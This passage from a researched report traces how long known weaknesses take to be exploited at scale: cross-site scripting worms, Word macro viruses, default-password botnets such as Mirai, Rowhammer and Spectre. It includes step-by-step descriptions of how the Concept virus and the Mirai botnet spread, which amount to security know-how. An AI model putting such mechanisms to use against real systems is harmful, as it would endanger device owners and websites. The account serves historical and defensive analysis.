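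The clearest criminal case is another MySpace worm, discovered on 1 December 2006. It hid in a video on members' profiles and replaced the menu with links to a false login page. It also sent the victim's contacts spam that led to a pornographic site with adware, software that displays unwanted advertisements. BetaNews' *QuickTime Helps Spread MySpace Worm* (2006) reported that F-Secure's research chief thought the aim was to steal logins "in mass quantities". The flaw behind the worm had been public for only about two weeks, although this class of flaw had been known for years.

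The size of this attack is uncertain. IT World Canada's *MySpace under virulent worm attack* reports that a security researcher checked 150 profiles and found close to a third infected. Applied to all of MySpace's 73 million registered users, that rate would mean over 20 million victims, but the check was informal and infected profiles tend to cluster among friends. The security company Websense said that MySpace had shut down hundreds of profiles (Gonsalves, 2006, *MySpace Shuts Down User Profiles Due To Worm Infection*). The true number may well be in the thousands, but neither figure establishes that.

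Grossman was therefore right that there would be more worms, but mostly wrong about what they would be like. None of the later worms is known to have infected more accounts than Samy's, and most of their authors seem to have wanted attention, work or a laugh. None of them led to the attack with a million browsers. This applies only to worms, which are hard to miss. Criminals who steal a few cookies at a time leave much less evidence, and Grossman told Computerworld New Zealand that most such cases go unreported.

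Destructive worms were rare even though flaws were plentiful. Microsoft dealt with more than 970 cases of cross-site scripting in its own services between January 2024 and mid-2025, according to its *Why XSS still matters* (2025). Destructive worms were probably rare because each worm of this kind depends on one site, whose owner can stop it for everyone at once. Yahoo's repair ended the 2006 worm immediately, without users having to install anything, whereas no single repair could have ended the SQL injection attacks of 2008.

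Criminals also had easier ways to reach the same people. In July 2006 a malicious advertisement on MySpace used a flaw in Windows to install adware on more than a million computers, according to SGMasood. In 2008 the Koobface worm used messages about supposed videos to trick Facebook and MySpace users into downloading malicious software, according to Scientific American's *OMG, 'Koobface' worm gets up in the grill of Facebook and MySpace*. Both methods gave criminals access to a victim's computer, which was usually worth more than access to a social network profile.

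### Measuring the lag

The length of the lag depends on which attack counts and on where the clock starts:

| Starting point | Samy worm, October 2005 | MySpace login theft, December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail demonstration, August 1998 | 7 years 1 month | 8 years 3 months |
| CERT advisory, February 2000 | 5 years 8 months | 6 years 10 months |

The 2000 advisory is the better starting point for cross-site scripting as a whole, because CERT explained how to recognise the mistake on any website and gave examples that a reader could adapt. Cervenka had shown it only in Hotmail, in 1998. However, Hotmail's hole was of the stored kind, like the one Samy used, so measuring that kind alone from 1998 makes the interval before the worm about a year and a half longer.

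The lag from the advisory to exploitation at scale is under six years if a prank counts. For profitable crime it is at least six years and ten months, and longer if the December 2006 worm infected only hundreds of profiles. Smaller crimes don't establish when exploitation reached that scale. In 2004 somebody planted code on SunTrust Bank's website to ask customers for their account details. ITPro's *eBay UK users warned of cross-site scripting attacks in listings* reported that in 2014 criminals used scripts in eBay listings to send buyers to fake login pages. ITPro's *100 fake eBay listings put users' privacy at risk* reported about 100 such listings but gave no count of the buyers who lost their passwords. Fifteen years after the first demonstration, eBay still had no plans to ban scripts from its listings.

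## Macro malware in office documents

SQL injection took nine years to go from a published method to mass exploitation, and cross-site scripting took nearly six. Macro viruses in office documents took at most a year and a half, counting from the first working demonstration. The early viruses were mostly a nuisance and had almost disappeared by the mid-2000s. Criminals started using macros to steal banking details in 2014, and largely stopped after Microsoft changed a default setting in 2022.

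### How one document infects the next

A macro is a small program that automates work inside an application, such as formatting a report. In the 1990s Microsoft Word ran some macros without asking the user. One named AutoOpen ran when somebody opened the file containing it, and one named AutoClose ran when they closed it. Most people believed that only programs could carry viruses and that documents were safe to open.

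Word kept macros for general use in a file named NORMAL.DOT, the template for every new document unless the user chose another. The Concept virus, which appeared in the summer of 1995, spread by way of this file. Sarah Gordon, in *What a (Winword.)Concept*, an analysis for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, describes the steps:

1. The user opened an infected document, and Word ran its AutoOpen macro.
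2. The macro checked whether the virus was already on the computer. If it wasn't, the macro copied four macros into NORMAL.DOT.
3. One of the four had the same name as Word's own Save As command. Word ran a macro in preference to a built-in command of the same name, so it now ran the virus's version.
4. Each time the user saved a document with Save As, that macro copied the virus into the document.

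The one obstacle was that Word could store macros only in templates, not in ordinary documents. As Joel McNamara explains in *Document Macro Viruses*, a virus could get around this by saving the document in the template format but keeping the usual .DOC extension. Word identified the format from the file's contents, while the user saw what looked like a normal document.

Gordon complains that Word had "no concept of privilege", so a macro from a stranger's document could permanently change how the program worked. The virus ran inside Word rather than directly on the operating system, so it could infect Macintosh computers as well as PCs. Its techniques were simple enough for almost anyone to copy. Antivirus programs did not normally scan documents, and Word's file format was largely undocumented. Krukov recalls in *Throwback Thursday* (1996) that researchers spent a lot of time reconstructing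 the format just to find the macros in a file.

### The warning of 1989 and the demonstration of 1994

Specialists had expected macro viruses for years. O'Reilly's chapter *Macro Viruses* reports that Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed them in the 1980s and that Harold Highland wrote a security paper about them in 1989. In an editorial about Concept, Virus Bulletin (1995) noted that researchers had described macro viruses for the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 before the early 1990s, and remarked on how long a real one had taken to appear.

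McNamara wrote a working macro virus for Word, with code dated 17 December 1994. It did no damage and showed each step in a box on the screen. His paper gives the full code and instructions for building a similar document by hand. He predicted it was "only a matter of time" before malicious virus writers discovered the method. Concept began to circulate in July or August 1995, about six years after Highland's paper and seven or eight months after McNamara's code.

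The shorter interval is uncertain because the date in the code is when McNamara wrote it, and other people may not have been able to read it until later. The O'Reilly chapter says that the first macro virus for Microsoft Office was released in December 1994. But the Virus Bulletin editorial and Gordon's analysis, both from nine months later, discuss where the idea came from without mentioning McNamara. If McNamara's paper became public only after Concept appeared, there was no public demonstration in Word before the epidemic from which to measure a lag.

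Concept's author may not have needed the paper, since McNamara's virus spread when the user closed a document, while Concept used AutoOpen and the Save As command. One of Concept's four macros never ran and contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point". So Concept was probably a demonstration too, though its author released it on people who had not agreed to take part.

### Why Lotus 1-2-3 had no epidemic

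Lotus 1-2-3 was perhaps the first widely used program with a macro language, and researchers had shown long before Concept that one of its macros could copy itself from file to file. No epidemic followed, which perplexed the antivirus industry, according to the O'Reilly chapter. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, attributes this to the program's simple macro language, which could open and save files only through the menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on their screens.

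Visibility alone can't explain it, because Concept displayed a box containing the number 1 when it infected a computer and still became the most widespread virus up to that time. But the box appeared only once, and an unexplained number is easier to ignore than menus that open by themselves.

A virus also spreads only if people exchange files. According to Krukov, somebody wrote a macro virus for the word processor AmiPro, but its users seldom sent each other documents, whereas Word documents were a standard way of passing on information. Word for Windows had been able to run automatic macros since its first version in 1989, so that ability was not enough by itself. The growth of email probably helped. In a survey from early 1997, 36 per cent of macro infections had arrived as email attachments, compared with 2 per cent of infections by boot viruses, an older type that spread on floppy disks.

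Lotus 1-2-3 was therefore a popular program with a known weakness that was too awkward to exploit. This is a reason to distrust the six-year lag. The early warnings were about macros in general or Lotus in particular, and for part of that time virus writers had no target that was both easy to infect and widely enough used.

### How far Concept spread

Virus Bulletin's table for July 1995 contained 148 virus reports, none of them of Concept. In its October issue, Virus Bulletin had 5 reports of Concept out of 138, and had also found the virus on a commercial CD-ROM of tools for Windows professionals.

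The best figures on its later spread come from a survey by the US National Computer Security Association (NCSA, 1997). The NCSA interviewed the people responsible for dealing with viruses at 300 North American sites, chosen at random from a list of sites with 500 or more PCs. Together they looked after about 729,000 PCs. The survey's sponsors included several antivirus companies. The NCSA gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points for questions put to the whole sample, but warns that respondents' estimates of how many infections they had seen could be off by as much as 50 per cent.

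NCSA reports that Concept had infected 49 per cent of the sites. That figure seems to add the 34 per cent that named Concept to the 15 per cent that said only "Word Macro". Some of the second group may have had a different virus, and some sites may have given both answers, so the true share is between a third and a half. Even a third would be remarkable for a virus less than two years old.

Respondents also recalled earlier periods, with 19 per cent of sites reporting Concept in the first half of 1996, for a total of about 11,500 infections. A fifth of all large sites in North America, plus the smaller businesses and homes that the survey left out, almost certainly amounts to thousands of unrelated victims. Concept had therefore reached the scale threshold by mid-1996, and perhaps by the end of 1995.

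| Starting point | First spread, summer 1995 | At scale, by mid-1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Highland's paper, 1989 | about 6 years | about 7 years at most |
| McNamara's code, December 1994 | 7 to 8 months | about 18 months at most |

Like the Samy worm, Concept counts as exploitation at scale even though nobody is known to have profited from it. Viruses still cost their victims money. A third of the sites had suffered an outbreak affecting at least 25 machines, disks or files in the previous fourteen months, and the sites estimated that these outbreaks cost an average of $8,366.

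### Infection rates from 1996 to 2000

The association, later renamed the International Computer Security Association (ICSA), repeated the survey every year. Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* reproduces the survey's infection rates for January and February of each year. They rose from 10 infections a month per 1,000 PCs in 1996 to 21 in 1997, 32 in 1998, 80 in 1999 and 91 in 2000.

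These rates cover viruses of all types. Macro viruses made up most reported infections in the late 1990s (about 80 per cent in the 1997 survey), but they cannot account for all of the rise. Larry Bridwell of ICSA said in Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998) that better monitoring tools were also finding more infections.

The rates are rough even for a single year. NCSA's 1997 report gives two figures for January 1997, 15 and 35 per 1,000 PCs, depending on the calculation. Still, errors of this size can't explain the overall trend. Even if the true rate was twice the reported figure in 1996 and half the reported figure in 2000, the infection rate would have more than doubled.

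### Melissa

Concept spread only when somebody passed on an infected document. Melissa, which appeared in late March 1999, sent the documents itself. According to Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware*, it arrived as a Word file with a list of 80 pornographic websites. When the user opened the file, the macro mailed it to fifty people in the user's address book. If every recipient had opened it, three rounds would have reached 125,000 people.

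Not everyone did, but the messages overloaded many companies' mail servers. Trend Micro's claim that Melissa infected more than 20 per cent of the world's computers has no stated method and is hard to believe.

The Stanford page attributes the jump in infections from 32 to 80 partly to Melissa. This can't be right, because the 1999 figure covers only January and February, before Melissa appeared. Happy99, an email virus that did not use macros, was already spreading in those months and may explain some of the rise. Melissa increased the speed at which a macro virus could spread, but macro viruses were already the most common kind of virus.

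### Why the first wave ended

McNamara had recommended that Word ask before running an automatic macro, and Gordon had recommended that it alert users to changes in their global settings. Microsoft added a warning for documents that contained macros and also tried to block individual viruses. Office 97, introduced in January 1997, translated old macros into a new language, except for those of Concept and two other common viruses, according to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999). Many other viruses survived the translation.

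Infections kept rising until April 2000. Bontchev (2006), in *The real reason for the decline of the macro virus*, argues that the warnings had failed because most users clicked "OK" without thinking. The effective measure was a setting that made Office silently ignore any macro without a digital signature from a source the user had marked as trusted. Users therefore did not know that there was a macro to allow. The setting caused little inconvenience because people often exchanged documents but rarely macros. Microsoft introduced it in Office 2000 and turned it on by default in later versions.

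Bontchev was one of the experts who had suggested the measure, so he had some stake in its success. The new default can't have started the decline, because infections peaked in April 2000 and the next version of Office did not come out until 2001. Companies then took years to replace older copies. Virus writers had meanwhile found other methods, which may partly explain the decline. The LoveLetter worm of May 2000, an email attachment written as a script rather than a macro, caused nearly 80 per cent of that year's virus incidents in ICSA's survey. The new default probably did help keep macro viruses down after 2001.

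Apart from a brief rise in 2006, macro malware stayed rare for more than a decade.

### Criminals return in 2014

In April 2014 criminals began using Word documents with macros to distribute ZeuS, a program that steals passwords and other data. In November a second group of attacks used the same method to install Dridex, which targeted customers of European banks. Other malware followed within months, including Vawtrak, which targeted customers of Bank of America, HSBC and other large banks. Trend Micro gives no number of victims for any of these attacks, so 2014 is a reasonable date for the criminals' return to macros, but not for exploitation at scale.

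These macros installed a second program that did the stealing. They did not copy themselves into other documents as Concept had, and the criminals instead sent out the documents by email. The method used old principles for a new purpose, almost twenty years after McNamara's demonstration.

By then, Office disabled macros in such documents by default, but no longer silently. It displayed a notice with a button for turning them on. Attackers had to get the recipient to press the button, usually with a message claiming that the document was important and that its contents would appear only once macros were enabled. Bontchev had warned about this situation, in which the user again decided whether macros ran.

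In 2016, as macro malware was rising again, Microsoft added an option to block macros in Office 2016 (Martin, 2016, *Throwback Thursday*). But the option was off by default, and criminals kept using macros for another six years.

### The default of 2022

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced in *Helping users stay safe* (Kellie_msft, 2022) that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. When Office finds this label on a document with macros, it no longer offers the button to enable them. A user who still wants to run the macros has to take a more deliberate step, such as removing the label.

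Microsoft released the change in a preview version of Office on 12 April, according to its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. It then suspended the release, resumed it on 20 July, and began to bring the block to the main version of Office on 27 July. Sophos complained in *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* that this simple change had taken Microsoft more than twenty years.

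Two security companies measured how macro attacks changed. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counted email campaigns that the company's researchers analysed by hand, and Computer Weekly reported some of the numbers behind the report's percentages. IBM counted spam emails with macro documents attached.

| What the company counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
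| Macro documents as attachments (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | down about 66% |
| Campaigns using macros in Visual Basic, the main macro language (Computer Weekly) | October 2021 to June 2022 | from just under 70 to about 21 |
| Campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | up nearly 175% |
| Spam with Visual Basic macro documents (IBM) | 2023, compared with a year earlier | down 93% |

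Proofpoint's figures end in June, a month before the block reached the main version of Office, so blocked attacks cannot directly explain most of the fall it measured. Attackers seem to have changed their methods because they knew the block was coming. Some may also have reacted to an earlier restriction, announced in October 2021, on an older type of Excel macro. Individual groups also affect the counts. Use of that older type jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active that month.

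IBM's figures are better evidence of the block's effect because they cover a period when it was in force. IBM saw almost no macro spam after late March 2023. Neither company had a comparison group of users without the block, but such a steep fall so soon after the change is hard to explain any other way.

### What attackers used instead

The block depends on the Mark of the Web, and attackers soon looked for ways to avoid this label. Some put the document inside a container file, such as an ISO disk image or a RAR archive. The downloaded container carried the label, but the document inside it did not. The victim still had to enable the macros, as before the block.

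Many attackers dropped macros and used the container to deliver either a harmful program or a Windows shortcut that would start one. Proofpoint found that campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, which suggests they had been rare before. At least ten of the groups it followed had started using shortcuts since February. Excel add-ins, which Proofpoint had expected to become the main replacement, increased only slightly.

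None of the replacements became standard. IBM describes short-lived campaigns that used OneNote files or hid malicious code inside a web page attached to the email. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that criminals who break in by email had abandoned fixed, predictable methods and now switched rapidly between methods, largely because of Microsoft's block. Constantly changing methods presumably raised their costs. But both companies counted attacks rather than infected computers, so their figures don't show how many people the new default protected.

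## Default passwords and the botnets of connected devices

An attacker can log in over the internet to a camera, router or video recorder that still has its factory password. Unlike macro malware, this doesn't require anyone to open a document. Instructions for building a botnet from these devices were public by 2008. An anonymous researcher hijacked 420,000 of them in 2012, and by 2016 criminals were hijacking them for money. Several governments have since banned shared factory passwords.

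### How one device finds the next

A security camera contains a small computer, and many models let a technician log in remotely and type commands. Manufacturers often install the same software on every unit, with the same username and a password such as "admin" or "xc3511". Anyone can find these in the manual or with a search engine. Owners seldom change them because the camera works either way, and some models don't allow changes.

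The best-documented botnet of this kind is Mirai, which appeared in August 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), describe how it spread:

1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old method of remote login.
2. When a machine answered, the device tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62.
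3. If one worked, it sent the address and the login to the attacker's server.
4. A separate program logged in, worked out what processor the machine had and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down Telnet and any rival malware, and began scanning while it waited for orders.

Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so a later scan could find the device and infect it again. Mirai needed only a list of default passwords to get in, whereas Asprox needed a flaw in each website it attacked.

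### Eight years of warnings

The first known botnet of home routers was psyb0t. Cui and Stolfo's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (2010) dates its discovery to 2008, though the press article it cites is from 2009. Psyb0t logged in with default passwords, then blocked the router's administration pages to keep other attackers out. Its operators shut it down soon after a group that tracks botnets announced its existence, so it may have been a trial run. The paper also cites a 2008 hacker's guide to taking over such routers by guessing passwords and installing an existing attack program.

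Cui, Song and colleagues at Columbia University had begun scanning the internet for these devices. Their paper *Brave New World* (2009) called the devices highly attractive targets. According to Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet*, the researchers concluded that someone could build a large botnet from them alone.

The scanner in the 2010 paper covered 3.2 billion addresses and recognised 73 types of device whose factory logins were easy to find. It tried only the known login for each type. Of the 3.9 million such devices it found, 540,435 (13.8 per cent) accepted the login and gave it full control.

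Three types of device made up 55 per cent of the open devices, and an attacker could control all three through similar Telnet logins. This made a mass attack feasible, though many people had thought connected devices were too varied for one. Two internet providers in Asia had more than 300,000 of the open devices between them. Few owners fixed the problem on their own. In April 2010 the researchers retested 102,896 devices that they had found open the previous December. About half no longer answered, perhaps because they were switched off or had a new address, but 96.75 per cent of the devices that answered still accepted the factory login.

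Cui and Stolfo thought it "only a matter of time" before attackers exploited such devices systematically, but they were mainly thinking of theft, such as copying documents from office printers. The use that grew was flooding websites with traffic, which they said attackers had already done with these devices.

In 2012 an anonymous researcher ran a much larger experiment without permission, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Built Sketchy 420k Node Botnet to Conduct "Internet Census"*. The researcher logged in to webcams, routers and printers using empty or obvious passwords such as "root", and turned 420,000 of them into a botnet called Carna. The researcher used Carna to map the internet, counted about 1.2 million unprotected devices, and posted the results to a public mailing list for security specialists.

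Bashlite, which appeared in 2014, used the same weakness for attacks. It had only 6 usernames and 14 passwords, and Mirai's list later included nearly all of them. Slides for a 2018 talk by Antonakakis and colleagues give Bashlite's size in 2015 as a million devices. But their paper gives no size for Bashlite and describes Mirai as the first botnet of connected devices to become a high-profile threat.

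### How researchers counted Mirai

Counting infected devices is hard because home connections often change address, so one camera can be counted dozens of times. Antonakakis and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that are almost all unused. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive is scanning.

Mirai's scans were easy to recognise because it set the sequence number in each connection request, which is normally random, to the address it was contacting. Merit, the network that ran the telescope, says this was probably to make scanning faster. A random sequence number has a one in 2³² chance (about one in 4.3 billion) of matching the address. The researchers found 116.2 billion matches among the 370 billion packets that the telescope received in seven months, whereas chance would have produced about 86.

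Those requests came from 55.4 million addresses, but the researchers measured the botnet's size by counting the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour, and never found more than about 600,000. The figure of one million for Bashlite may also be too high if it counts addresses over time.

### From one scan to 600,000 devices

Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single address at an American hosting company. The botnet appeared about forty minutes after the scan ended. In its first minute 834 devices were scanning, and it had infected 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after twenty hours. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, which was slower than Code Red or Blaster, perhaps because cameras have weak processors and slow connections.

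In September the botnet levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Over 40 per cent of them were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. The often-quoted peak of 600,000 came at the end of November, a few days after some operators added an attack on a software flaw in home routers. That attack brought in hundreds of thousands of new devices, many of them in Europe. The number fell after Deutsche Telekom and others patched their customers' routers. Default passwords alone therefore gave Mirai about 300,000 devices at a time.

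By the end of February 2017 about 100,000 were left. The number on Telefónica's network in Colombia had dropped by 98.5 per cent since September, and on two other providers' networks it had dropped by at least 80 per cent. Owners are unlikely to have changed that many passwords at once, so the providers had probably intervened.

### Krebs and Dyn

Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 September 2016 they attacked Krebs on Security, a journalist's website about computer crime, with 623 gigabits per second of traffic. This was 35 times the size of the average attack on the site, which had faced 268 others since 2012, and about five times what Grossman had once imagined a million hijacked browsers could send. Akamai, which was then protecting the site, sampled 12,847 of the attacking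 addresses, and 96.4 per cent of them were also sending Mirai's scans to the telescope.

A month later, on 21 October, attacks on Dyn made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other large sites hard to reach. Nobody had attacked these sites directly, but they relied on Dyn to translate their names into internet addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming services and disrupted the other sites by accident. The same botnet was attacking PlayStation and Xbox servers that day, and the Dyn machines it hit handled addresses for PlayStation. Only 71 per cent of the attacking addresses matched those seen running Mirai's scans, so other machines may have taken part.

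### What the release of the code changed

On 30 September, between the attacks on Krebs and Dyn, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacker forum. Until then one botnet had dominated. By February the researchers had identified 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but the two attacks came from different groups. Between November and February the researchers also found 48 new versions of the password list.

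The release increased the number of operators much more than the number of infected devices. Until the router flaw appeared in late November, the number of infected devices stayed at or below its September level, so the new operators were largely competing for the same cameras. They also attacked one another. Of the 484 control servers that Akamai saw sending commands, 47 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

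The code has lasted much longer than the original botnet. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) found that by then the most popular versions had very little in common.

### Who paid for the attacks

A camera holds little that a thief can sell, but its internet connection can carry attack traffic. People were already paying "booter" services to knock chosen targets offline. Many of these customers play video games or run game servers.

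Mirai's targets look as if they were chosen by customers of such a service. In five months Akamai recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. They included Minecraft servers in Brazil, the online game RuneScape, a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's site and a Liberian telephone company, which alone suffered 616 attacks. One person is unlikely to have had a grudge against all of them. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers saw the attack commands but not the payments. However, *DDoS in the IoT* (Kolias and Kambourakis, 2017) reports that people offered Mirai botnets of up to 400,000 devices for rent after the code came out.

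Nobody built this business in 2010, when half a million devices were already open, perhaps because booters did not need it. An earlier study had found that 74 per cent of their attacks used amplification, which requires no botnet. The attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and tricks them into sending large replies to the target. Mirai used amplification in only 2.8 per cent of its attacks because it had enough devices to do without it. Running a botnet of cameras also took much less skill once Mirai's code was freely available.

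### The lag

The best starting point is the hacker's guide of 2008, because it gave other people a method. Logging in with a factory password is much older, but the guide combined it with software for controlling many routers at once. The answer then depends on which botnet counts:

| Botnet | Devices | Time since the 2008 guide |
|---|---|---|
| psyb0t, 2008 or 2009 | not established | about a year at most |
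| Carna, 2012 | 420,000 | about 4 years |
| Bashlite, 2015 | perhaps 1,000,000 | about 7 years |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 64,500 in the first 20 hours | about 8 years |

Carna counts as exploitation at scale, as the Samy worm did, so the lag is about four years, or seven or eight for profitable crime. Bashlite's figure is weak, but researchers in the Czech Republic saw attacks on their decoy devices rise sharply from the end of May 2016, two months before Mirai's first scan. *Large Network of Compromised Embedded Devices Found* (Yang, 2016) reported that the network behind those attacks was growing by tens of thousands of devices a day. If psyb0t infected thousands of routers, all of these lags are too long. Cui and Stolfo describe the router botnets of that time as "modest size", and nobody had published a detailed analysis of psyb0t.

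### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

The largest botnets have grown since Mirai. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru had between one and four million devices. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Arelion, another network company, put the number at more than 500,000. PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) reported that Aisuru and its relative KimWolf produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025, the largest made public at the time. That attack was fifty times the size of the one on Krebs.

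On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against these two botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices, which makes the top of Cloudflare's range for Aisuru alone look too high. It also says that the operators sold access to other criminals and that some attackers demanded money from victims to stop the attacks.

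Attacks of over one terabit per second rose sixfold in the three months after the operation before they fell, so it is hard to credit the operation with the fall. Cloudflare counted 935 of these attacks in the first half of 2026, 805 of them in the second quarter, which leaves 130 for the first. Part of the rise may have come from amplification, which became more common in the second quarter. The count fell to 251 in the third quarter, still nearly twice the first-quarter figure, and Cloudflare thought the arrests and seizures were a possible reason. In August 2026 it still blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai's.

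It is unclear how many of today's infected devices were compromised through a default password. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) examined four descendants of Mirai, all of which still tried lists of common logins but also exploited newer software flaws. Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, also guesses passwords, and Fortinet's analysis, republished by ASCII.jp (2026), lists ten known flaws that it exploits, the oldest from 2007. According to Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026), the botnet can also make money by routing other people's traffic through a victim's connection, which hides the traffic's origin. KimWolf and JackSkid allegedly infected devices behind firewalls, which a simple scan of the internet would not have reached.

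### Have the bans worked?

California banned default passwords in 2018, and the ban took effect in 2020 (Schneier 2024, *The UK Bans Default Passwords*). The UK followed on 29 April 2024. Its rules require each password to be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and bar manufacturers from using guessable passwords or simple number series (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*). The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Similar rules in Australia cover products made from 4 March 2026 (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Security standards for smart devices and consumer grade rules*).

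The best evidence on British compliance comes from just before the ban. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 17 of 33 manufacturers met the password rule for all their products. The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting a breach, so the true share was probably lower. At the deadline, the testing company SafeShark reported that 92 of 124 products failed the new law, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. But a product could fail for missing paperwork, and SafeShark has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the tests.

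More recent figures look better. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of the security advice that consumers receive, cites a check of the manuals for 170 devices, of which 4.7 per cent came with a default password. The study's own tests of six devices found no shared passwords, even on the camera. These results suggest default passwords are now uncommon on new consumer products. They don't show that the law is the reason, because nobody had checked a comparable sample before 2024, and manufacturers had been hearing about Mirai for years.

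Moor, of the IoT Security Foundation, does credit the British law with a measurable change, but in a different requirement, that manufacturers tell people how to report a security flaw. At nearly all of 15 large retailers, more than 60 per cent of the popular manufacturers sampled now do this. Outsiders can easily check by looking at the manufacturer's website. The government was still collecting businesses' views for its interim review in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

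An effect on botnets would be harder to find, and there may not be one yet. The bans apply to new products, while routers and cameras stay in use for years and, as Cui and Stolfo found, hardly anyone changes their passwords. Most of the devices Mirai infected were in countries these laws don't cover. Attackers now also exploit software flaws, so a camera with a good password may still be vulnerable. However, manufacturers often sell the same model everywhere, so a British or Californian rule could protect buyers in Brazil as well. Comparing infection rates in countries with and without a ban would then be a poor test of the bans' effect.

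## Known weaknesses that were never exploited at scale

The histories of SQL injection, cross-site scripting, office macros and default passwords are well documented because all four were eventually exploited at scale. Their average lag between becoming known and being exploited at scale would be too short an estimate for known weaknesses in general, because it leaves out those that have not been exploited at scale. Lotus 1-2-3 macros, for example, were a known weakness that never led to an epidemic. Better-known cases are Rowhammer, the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and adversarial examples against image recognition.

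### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores bits as electric charges in closely packed rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. A program can use this to change memory it has no permission to write to. Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested for *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). In March 2015, researchers at Google used flipped bits to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. The worry was that no software update could properly repair chips already sold, and that a web page might be enough to attack them.

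Researchers have since confirmed much of this. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites attacks that run in a browser, as well as attacks on newer kinds of memory and on graphics cards. Yet no criminal campaign using Rowhammer has come to light in twelve years. An attack from August 2026, described in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), suggests why. A team at the University of Toronto got past the error correction that Nvidia recommends as protection, but the attacker must already be able to run programs on the graphics card, and the researchers hammered each section of memory for 24 hours. With error correction on, the hammering produced one error that the card failed to detect and eleven that each stopped every program running on it. Criminals who can already run a program on someone's computer usually have quicker and quieter ways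 to take it over, such as a software bug.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors. Nearly every computer and phone was vulnerable to at least one of them. Both use the way a processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work has already changed which data are in the cache, its fast memory. An attacker's program can detect the change by timing its own memory reads, and so work out data it isn't allowed to read. Spectre makes another program leak its secrets in this way, while Meltdown let a program read the operating system's protected memory. The researchers also showed that a script could use Spectre to read the memory of the browser running it, so it seemed that any website or advertisement might steal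 visitors' passwords.

In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. They seemed to come from a commercial tool for testing security, and no known theft followed. Researchers keep finding new variants. In September 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported one whose targets include the part of a browser that prepares scripts to run.

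Meltdown could read hundreds of kilobytes a second, but the makers of the main operating systems released updates against it within days. Spectre is harder to repair and usually much slower. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports an attack on one recent processor that ran at 338 bytes per second. Copying a gigabyte at that rate would take 34 days. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stole a login token, at no more than 12 bits per second, from a program sharing a Cloudflare server with theirs. Cloudflare says it has dealt with the attack. A thief using Spectre also has to find a password among everything else in memory, whereas a fake login page gets it directly from the user and works on any processor.

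### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network trained to name what a picture shows. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that calculated changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier name the wrong object. The altered picture often fooled other networks too. The best-known fear concerned self-driving cars. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a classifier to read it as a speed limit sign.

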